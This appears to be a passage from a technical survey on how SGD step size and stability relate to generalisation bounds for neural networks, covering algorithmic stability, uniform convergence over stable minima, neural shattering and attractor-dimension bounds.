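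Hardt and colleagues prove a useful bound for such steps by relying on a delay. If training goes through the data in random order, the two runs are identical until the changed example comes up, typically thousands of steps in when there are 10,000 examples. By then the steps are tiny. For losses between 0 and 1, the gap is at most a constant times

T^(βc/(βc+1)) / n

With L, β and c all equal to 1, the full formula gives 0.09 for ten passes over 10,000 examples, while the convex bound for the same steps is 0.0024. The schedule is also very restrictive. Its steps add up to about 12 over the ten passes, and the last nine contribute only 2.3 of that. Full-batch training doesn't benefit from the delay, because its first step already uses the changed example. Hardt and colleagues couldn't prove reasonable stability for full-batch training without convexity.

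Zhang and colleagues found a tighter bound for step sizes of c/t. They also proved that with constant step sizes, the distance between the runs can grow exponentially on some non-convex losses. A guarantee for constant step sizes must therefore also rely on some property of the network or the data.

Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) use one such property in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Like Gronich and Vardi, they study networks where multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the predicted class, so only the direction of the weights matters. For networks whose output grows as the cube of the weights' size, they prove a bound for steps that shrink like 1/√t, because the weights also shrink and the effective step in direction falls like 1/t. When they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training was faster and the network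 more accurate with 1/√t steps than with 1/t steps.

But the proof assumes that the labels are noisy and that the training loss never drops below half the lowest achievable test loss, with both losses measured after rescaling the weights to length 1. It therefore does not cover networks that fit every noisy label, which are the ones whose generalisation most needs explaining.

### Overfitting after one more pass

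The convex bound also requires a smooth loss, one whose slope changes gradually. Suppose the loss is |w|, which has a kink at zero, and two runs are at 0.01 and −0.01. A step of size 0.1 moves them to −0.09 and 0.09, nine times as far apart. In general, each shared step can increase the squared distance by as much as 4η²L², so the distance can reach about 2ηL√T after T steps. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent can be this much less stable on losses with kinks.

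At a step size of 1/√n, this distance is 2L after one pass, whatever the size of the dataset. A stability bound is then useless, though classical theory still guarantees an excess test loss of order 1/√n after one pass. In *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) proved that after a second pass at the same step size, the excess test loss can stay above a constant that doesn't shrink with more data.

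The construction starts from more than 2ⁿ directions in weight space, where n is the number of training examples, with no two directions closely aligned. Each example is a random subset that contains each direction with probability one half. The loss on an example increases if the weights move far enough along a direction in its subset, and otherwise stays at a minimum value. Each direction is missing from all n training examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Since there are more than 2ⁿ directions, at least one is more likely than not to be missing from every training example. Moving far enough along that direction leaves this part of the training loss at its minimum but increases the loss on the half of new examples that contain it.

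The loss must also push the weights in that direction. The researchers add a second term with kinks, where a convex function has several valid slopes, and design the loss so that the slope depends on the exact position of the weights. During the first pass, the weights stay close to zero, but their small movements record which examples have appeared. By the end of the pass, this record is complete and identifies a missing direction, and the slopes then move the weights along it. This can't happen earlier because the weights can't contain information about examples that training hasn't used yet.

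From the second pass on, the worst-case excess loss is of order

η√T + 1/(ηT)

up to a maximum of order 1. For two passes, the best step size is of order n^(−3/4), and it gives an excess loss of order n^(−1/4). For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, that is 0.1, compared with 0.01 after a single pass. Getting back to 0.01 would take 10,000 passes at a step size of 0.000001. Those steps add up to 100, the same as in one pass at 0.01, while two passes at 0.01 add up to only 200 and can overfit badly. So the sum of the step sizes isn't enough to predict overfitting here.

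With a smooth convex loss, by contrast, a second pass at 0.01 only raises the bound on the gap from 0.02 to 0.04. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open the exact rate in the smooth case.

The result is a rather artificial worst case. The number of weights has to grow in proportion to the number of examples, and the constants are poor. For runs of at least 34 passes at this step size, the central lemma guarantees an excess loss of only about 0.00004. Real ReLU networks also have kinks, but the image networks in the noisy-label experiments trained for dozens of passes at large step sizes without any such collapse.

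A second theorem shows that a single pass with a step size of 1/√n can leave a constant gap between training and test loss, even though the test loss is close to the best possible. In this construction, some direction appears by chance in all of the first n/16 examples and in none of the later ones, although new examples almost never contain it. The weights move along this direction during the rest of the pass, which raises the loss on the early examples but hardly affects the test loss, so the model does worse on its training data than on new data. A single pass generalises well on such problems because every example is new when training reaches it, not because the gap is small.

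### A limit on slope from decaying steps

Stability limits how far apart two runs can move. One can also limit how far a single run moves from its starting weights, which limits how steep its function can become. A function's Lipschitz constant measures this steepness as the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. For a function of one variable, this is the steepest slope.

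In *Step by Step*, Sung, Khalil and colleagues (2025) cap each layer's step size at a value that adapts to the current gradients. With N examples, step t can move the layer's weights by at most 2Cg(t)/N, where C is a constant and g is a decay schedule chosen in advance. If the values of g have a finite sum, the total movement is finite too. The network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the factors by which its layers can stretch their inputs, provided the activation function doesn't stretch them further. Each factor is at most its value at the random start plus the distance the layer has moved.

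The decay can begin late. Suppose a two-layer network has one input, 100 hidden units and 100 training examples, and g is constant for 500 passes, then falls by about 3% per pass. With the adjustable constants set to 1, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is at least 940, but it barely changes after the decay. Without decay, the bound would reach about 48,000 after 10,000 passes. Sung and colleagues also prove a version for deeper networks, where the bound grows exponentially with depth.

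The bound on the generalisation gap is proportional to this Lipschitz bound multiplied by a factor that depends on the amount of data. With N training examples and d inputs, one term in that factor shrinks like N^(−1/d), so halving the term with ten inputs takes 1,024 times as much data. The guarantee has no practical value for images with thousands of inputs.

In the experiments, networks trained with a constant step size were about as smooth as those trained with a decaying one, which surprised the researchers. Decay guarantees a limit on the slope, but something else seems to keep networks smooth when the step size is constant.

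### Why the bounds favour small steps

All of these bounds on the gap get tighter as the steps shrink, and they are tightest at a step size of zero, when the model learns nothing from the data. So they don't explain why larger steps often help neural networks. *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024) reports training small networks to completion on Fashion-MNIST and a subset of CIFAR-10. Validation accuracy was roughly flat at step sizes below the 2/η stability limit, rose sharply above it, and fell again when the steps became too large.

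Tanaka and colleagues' noisy-label experiments conflict even more directly with the sum-of-steps bound. The network memorised less at the larger step size, and when the step size decayed, most of the harm occurred during the small steps at the end.

The theorems give upper limits on the generalisation gap, so they can still hold when the limit rises and the actual gap falls. Their assumptions also fail in these networks. The convex proof needs step sizes below 2/β, but networks often train at the edge of stability. *SGD with Large Learning Rates* (2026) notes that standard convergence arguments are of little use there either.

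Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found a far larger gap between training and test error with random labels than with true ones. A bound that depends only on the schedule, the number of examples and worst-case constants must therefore be large enough to cover the random-label gap even when the labels are true. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) adds that most stability bounds grow with training time, although in practice longer training often goes with better generalisation.

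Generalisation bounds can also account for where training ends up. *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD* (2021) derives a bound with one term for the path of training and another for the flatness of the final solution. In its experiments, raising the step size increased one term and reduced the other, so neither term alone could show how step size affects the bound. Larger steps can even improve a bound if it relies on the limit they place on sharpness, as in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023).

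### Where the bounds are useful

For smooth convex problems, the stability bound justifies several passes over the data as long as the sum of the step sizes stays small compared with n. It also justifies early stopping when n is too small for a longer run.

Hardt and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks trained for a fixed number of passes over the data. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at several constant step sizes, with no weight decay, dropout or image augmentation. Halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap. On ImageNet, step size affected the gap considerably more than model size did. But runs with smaller steps also cover less intrinsic time, so the smaller gap may only mean that they had learned less. When they trained two networks on datasets that differed in one example, the distance between the networks' weights grew more slowly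 than linearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allows exponential growth.

The bound also suggests halving the step size whenever the number of passes over the data doubles. In the language-model experiments of Baron and colleagues, the best learning rate fell by less than that, while the best weight decay rose. Weight decay helps in the non-convex theory too. With a penalty of strength μ, a shared step can multiply the distance between two runs by at most 1 + η(β − μ), rather than 1 + ηβ, so the same stability bound allows a longer run or larger steps.

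## Generalisation guarantees from the set of reachable solutions

Unlike the stability bounds, a guarantee based on the 2/η rule could get tighter as the step size grows. It would bound the generalisation gap simultaneously for every solution with sharpness at most 2/η, and a larger step size leaves fewer of these solutions.

### One bound for a whole set of functions

If someone picks a function before seeing the data, its training loss is an average of n independent losses and will probably be close to its test loss. This argument doesn't apply to a trained function, because training picks a function that does well on those particular examples. A uniform bound avoids the problem by limiting the gap between the two losses for every function that training might pick.

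For N functions and losses between 0 and 1, the gap is below

√(log(2N/δ)/(2n))

for all N of them at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is 0.014 for one function and only 0.030 for a million.

A network can compute infinitely many functions, so the proof replaces them with a finite list that includes a function within ε of each function in the set. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list. The gap is then at most about ε plus the bound for the list.

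Qiao and colleagues apply this to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single input, where stability limits the total bending of the function. With limited bending, the logarithm of the covering number grows like ε^(−1/2), so the gap is at most of order

ε + ε^(−1/4)/√n

The two terms balance at ε = n^(−2/5). Up to logarithmic factors, the gap is therefore of order n^(−2/5), or about 0.004 for a million examples if we ignore constants. The number of neurons doesn't appear, and the training loss doesn't have to be small.

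The limit on bending hardly restricts the function near the ends of the data, so the theorem covers only an interval away from them. For evenly spread inputs, the middle two thirds of the range is one such interval. The proof also assumes that the network's outputs are bounded.

The step size has a weak effect on this bound, which is proportional to the fifth root of 1/η plus a constant. If inputs and labels lie between −1 and 1, cutting the step size from 0.4 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by only 1.9.

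### From a small gap to a good fit

A small gap does not guarantee a good fit, since even a flat line has one. Qiao and colleagues therefore also bound the error, the average squared distance between the learned function and the true one at the training inputs. Inside the same kind of interval, this error is of order n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors. No method can achieve a better rate for all functions with limited bending. Kernel methods, including networks whose features stay fixed, have a strictly slower rate in the worst case.

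This result assumes that the solution is well optimised, meaning that its training loss on the interval is no higher than that of the true function. This condition is much weaker than interpolation, because the true function does not fit the noisy labels. Training met the condition after a small number of steps in the paper's experiments, but the paper does not prove that gradient descent always will. The condition fails when the step size is large enough to over-regularise.

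The guarantee is much weaker when it includes the ends of the data. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* covers the whole range of inputs and proves an error of order n^(−4/11), and it shows that no method can beat n^(−1/2) for every function the stability limit allows. For a million examples, these rates give 0.007 and 0.001, compared with 0.000016 for the interior.

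### Many inputs

The same paper extends the analysis to networks with d inputs:

f(x) = β + Σₖ vₖ max(0, wₖ·x − bₖ)

Each neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary. If the inputs lie within distance R of the origin and L is the training loss, every stable solution satisfies

Σₖ |vₖ| ‖wₖ‖ gₖ ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + (R + 1)√(2L)

The weight gₖ plays the same role as in the one-input bound, and it is small when neuron k is active on few examples.

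Suppose the inputs are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, and a neuron's boundary lies at distance t from the centre. The share of the ball beyond the boundary is of order (1 − t)^((d+1)/2). The weight contains the square of this share times the average distance past the boundary, so it is of order (1 − t)^(d+2). At t = 0.9, this expression falls from 0.001 when d = 1 to 10⁻¹² when d = 10, while the share of the data further than 0.9 from the centre grows from 10% to 65%. When d is large, the step size therefore restricts the function least near the edge of the ball, where most of the data are.

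The proof splits the ball into a core and a thin outer shell. In the core, g is large enough for a covering argument. In the shell, the proof uses a worst-case bound and relies on the shell containing few examples. Balancing the two gives a gap of at most order n^(−1/(2d+2)). The researchers also prove that for some data distributions, the gap of the worst stable solution is at least of order n^(−2/(d+1)), however one estimates the test loss from the data. For comparison, they cite a bound of order n^(−1/4) for solutions with small weights, such as those weight decay favours. This rate holds whatever the number of inputs.

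The table gives these rates for a million examples, ignoring constants, which can themselves depend on d.

| Inputs | Upper bound, stable solutions | Lower bound, worst stable solution | Upper bound, small weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.000001 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

The upper and lower bounds for stable solutions are far apart, so the true rate is unknown. But even the lower bound shows the curse of dimensionality, in which the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Halving the lower bound takes 45 times as much data with ten input variables and 47 million times as much with 50. A better proof can't remove this problem, because some stable solutions do have a large generalisation gap, though training might still avoid them.

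### Neural shattering

The lower bound uses functions built from many small caps on the surface of the ball. Each cap has its own neuron, which is active only there and rises to full height within it. Because g is so small near the surface, a network can combine a very large number of these neurons and still be stable. The researchers found that training produces similar neurons, which have large weights but are active on few examples, and they call this neural shattering.

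One experiment used a network of 2,048 neurons and 512 training examples with ten inputs each. The labels were a linear function plus noise with variance 1. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, the run reached the edge of stability, but each neuron ended up active on at most about 10% of the examples. The average squared error against the noise-free function was 1.105, about what a network would get by memorising all the noise. With a step size of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.1, every neuron stayed active and the error was 0.055.

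That comparison changes the step size and the weight decay together, so it can't separate their effects. An experiment with five inputs isolates the step size better. The researchers raised the step size and reduced the number of passes to keep the intrinsic time the same. More neurons then became active on only a small part of the data, and the weights of the neurons still active grew. In a five-input test with less noise, a large step size gave a higher error than a small one. This is the opposite of the one-input result, where large steps kept the network from fitting noise.

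More data also helped much less without weight decay. With five inputs and between 32 and 512 examples, the error fell roughly as n^(−0.1), so halving it would take about a thousand times as much data. With weight decay it fell faster than n^(−0.5), so four times as much data would be enough to halve it.

### Data that are hard to split

Real data are seldom spread evenly through a ball. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) shows that how well large steps protect against overfitting depends on how easily a flat boundary can separate a few examples from the rest.

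They measure this by the depth of a point, which is the smallest share of the data on one side of any flat boundary through it. Points are deep in the middle of the data and shallow near its outer edge. If a neuron's boundary crosses a region where every point has depth at least T, the neuron is active on at least a share T of the data, so stability limits its weights. As in the proof for the ball, a covering argument handles the deep region, and the shallow region adds at most an amount proportional to its share of the data.

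This gives much better rates when the data have a simple structure. If the inputs lie on several balls of dimension m inside a much higher-dimensional space, Liang and colleagues prove a gap of order n^(−1/(2m+4)), where the exponent depends on m rather than on the dimension of the full space. For data on lines (m = 1), that is 0.1 for a million examples, ignoring constants. But the bound also contains a factor of J^(4/m), where J is the number of balls. With 20 lines this factor is 160,000, and the bound wouldn't fall below 1 until n reached about 10³¹. The theorem describes how the gap should shrink with more data, but doesn't explain how small it is in practice.

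The experiments are more encouraging. When the data lay on 20 lines, the error fell at nearly the same rate whether the lines were in a space of 10 dimensions or 500.

Data on the surface of a sphere are the worst case, because a flat boundary can cut off any single point from all the others. A separate neuron can then fit each example. Such a neuron affects only one of the n predictions, so it adds curvature of only about 1/n. Liang and colleagues prove that a network with at most n neurons can fit any labels between −D and D on a sphere with a sharpness of at most

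1 + (D² + 2)/n

For 1,000 examples and D = 1, the sharpness is at most 1.003, so the solution is stable at step sizes up to 1.99. This holds even when the labels are pure noise, so no uniform bound over all stable solutions can be useful for such data.

The result also depends on the architecture. Without bias terms, the neurons' boundaries all pass through the centre of the sphere and can't cut off single points. For points spread evenly over the sphere, removing the bias terms restores a bound of roughly n^(−1/4).

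Liang and colleagues compared data on a sphere with data on 20 lines, both in 50 dimensions, using noise of variance 1 and the same training recipe. On the sphere, the network quickly memorised the noise, with an error of 1.02 against the true function, and most neurons were active on less than 10% of the examples. On the lines, the error was 0.07, and many neurons were active on 10–40% of the examples. They also trained on 30,000 MNIST images and 30,000 random Gaussian inputs, with noisy labels from the same true function. The network soon fitted the noise on the Gaussian inputs but went tens of thousands of steps without fitting it on the images. This suggests that real images are harder to split than random points, though the theory covers only networks with one hidden layer.

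### Can uniform bounds work at all?

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that a generalisation bound can fail even if it covers only the solutions that training actually finds, a restriction meant to exclude the bad stable solutions.

The tightest uniform bound that takes the training procedure into account applies only to the solutions that training returns on a chosen collection of datasets, which together have probability at least 1 − δ. It must limit the difference between test loss and training loss for every pairing of one of these solutions with a dataset in the collection, including datasets on which that solution wasn't trained.

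The main example is a linear classifier. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, a few signal inputs that reveal the label, and D inputs of pure noise. After one gradient step from zero on n examples, the signal inputs add 4y to the output on any example. The weights on the noise inputs are a sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. The noise inputs therefore add about 32y to the output on a training example. On a new example, they add a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D). If D is 1,000 times n, the standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier is wrong on about 4 new examples in 100,000.

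Suppose we reverse the sign of every noise input in the training set. The signal still adds 4y, but the noise adds −32y, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed dataset is as likely as the original. Any collection of datasets with at least three quarters of the probability must therefore contain some dataset along with its reverse. The bound must then cover a classifier with almost no test error and 100% error on a dataset in the collection, so it is close to 1. Discarding more solutions doesn't help, because all the remaining ones already generalise well.

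Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified every point in this new dataset, which was as likely as the original.

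The argument applies only to two-sided bounds, which also limit how far the training loss can exceed the test loss. The reversed datasets violate the bound in this direction, which is harmless. A one-sided bound might avoid the problem, but Nagarajan and Kolter know of no technique that gives a purely one-sided bound. They also don't rule out uniform bounds for training with an explicit penalty such as weight decay.

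### Bounding a simpler stand-in

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform bounds can fail for the trained model. They propose applying them to a stand-in Q that resembles the trained model h but depends less on the details of the training set. The gap of h then splits exactly into three parts:

gap of h = [test loss of h − test loss of Q] + [gap of Q] + [training loss of Q − training loss of h]

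A uniform bound handles the middle part, and other arguments handle the rest.

One example from Negrea and colleagues works much like Nagarajan and Kolter's. The inputs are strings of bits, and the classifier is right except on strings that are the exact opposite of a training example. Such strings almost never appear in new data, but the classifier gets all of them wrong. For the stand-in, Negrea and colleagues redraw the first k bits of every training example at random and average the resulting classifiers. This leaves the expected test loss unchanged but reduces the expected error on the opposites to about 2^(−k). With 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, redrawing 20 bits gives a bound of about 0.014 on the gap.

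Negrea and colleagues' other example is least squares with more features than data points, where the model fits every noisy label. The stand-in is the fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. They prove that a uniform bound works for the stand-in under known conditions on the eigenvalues, and they use an existing result to bound the extra error from fitting the noise. Computing the stand-in would require the noise-free labels, which real data doesn't include, but the proof only requires that the stand-in exists.

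Qiao and colleagues' result for functions of one input variable holds despite the objection. They prove a two-sided uniform bound that shrinks with more data, because a function with limited bending can't have the fine irregularities on which the counterexamples depend. With many input variables, these irregularities become possible near the edge of the data. The proofs for that case therefore use a uniform bound only where it works and another argument elsewhere, somewhat as Negrea and colleagues do.

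The failure on the sphere has a different cause from the one Nagarajan and Kolter describe. The classifiers they study all predict well, and only the method of proof fails. A better proof technique wouldn't help on the sphere, because the stable solutions there include networks that have memorised pure noise and predict badly. Training found one such network in an experiment by Liang and colleagues.

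### The set a noisy run keeps visiting

With a constant step size, mini-batch training usually doesn't settle at a single solution. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) bound the generalisation gap for the whole set of weights that such a run keeps visiting. To define this set, they fix an endless sequence of mini-batches and imagine starting runs from every point of a bounded region, ever further in the past. The weights that these runs have reached by now form the random attractor, which can be a fractal with far fewer dimensions than the network has weights.

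They bound its dimension by comparing how fast training stretches and shrinks small distances. Along a direction with curvature s, a mini-batch step multiplies them by a factor of |1 − ηs|, which is above 1 if s is above 2/η or negative. Let λₖ be the logarithm of the k-th largest factor, taking the largest value on the attractor and averaging over mini-batches. If j is the largest number for which λ₁ + … + λⱼ is still at least zero, the sharpness dimension is

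j + (λ₁ + … + λⱼ)/|λⱼ₊₁|

It is zero if λ₁ is negative, since every direction then shrinks.

For example, suppose one direction has a curvature of 2.1/η and all the others 0.01/η. Each step multiplies lengths along the first direction by 1.1 and along the others by 0.99. It takes about 9.5 of the shrinking directions to cancel the stretching, so the dimension is about 10.5. If the others had a curvature of 0.001/η, they would shrink more slowly and the dimension would be about 96. The sharpness (the largest eigenvalue) is the same in both cases, so it can't determine the dimension alone. Larger steps strengthen both the stretching and the shrinking, so the formula doesn't imply that larger steps reduce the dimension.

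For losses between 0 and 1, the main term in the bound on the gap is

2√(4 · dimension · log(1/r)/n)

where r is the distance within which the proof treats two sets of weights as the same. With 60,000 examples and r = 0.001, this falls below 1 only if the dimension is under about 540. Another term measures how much information the attractor contains about the training set, and it could be large if the network memorises. Tuci and colleagues also prove a version that replaces this term with a stability condition. The proofs assume smooth updates, which ReLU networks don't have, and stretching rates that are nearly the same across the attractor in the long run.

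Tuci and colleagues tested whether the sharpness dimension ranks training runs correctly, which is easier than giving a small bound. They trained a network with 12,960 weights on MNIST at 25 combinations of step size and batch size. The dimension tracked the generalisation gap better than the other measures they tried, while λ₁ alone had a weak negative correlation with the gap. In a network with 278,800 weights, the dimension did best over the whole grid, but another measure, based on the shape of the training path, did slightly better when only the step size or only the batch size varied. For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, ordinary sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the loss gap under AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations with the loss gap across three optimisers.

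The measurement takes a lot of computation because it requires all the eigenvalues of the Hessian, including the many near zero, averaged over mini-batches. Tuci and colleagues could compute them exactly only for the smallest network and used a randomised estimate for the others. They also measured the Hessian at weights near the end of training, although the definition uses the largest values over the whole attractor.

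### When the step size changes

All of the bounds on stable solutions assume a constant step size, but they can be adapted to other schedules. The proofs use only the sharpness of the solution, and 1/η appears because it is half the largest sharpness at which gradient descent is stable. If a run with a changing step size ends at sharpness S, S/2 can replace 1/η, with a small correction for measuring S on the same data.

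Without that measurement, only the final step size gives a guarantee. Decaying the step size to a tenth of its peak raises the one-input bound on the gap by a factor of at most about 1.6. Decaying it to zero removes the guarantee, because 2/η then has no upper limit. The sharpness may stay low if the decay is short, but in the edge-of-stability experiments of 2021 it began rising as soon as the researchers cut the step size.

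The attractor bound assumes that training repeats the same kind of update forever, so it doesn't cover learning-rate decay either. Algorithmic stability bounds cover changing schedules, but for non-convex losses, the general version needs steps that shrink like 1/t, much faster than in the common cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules.
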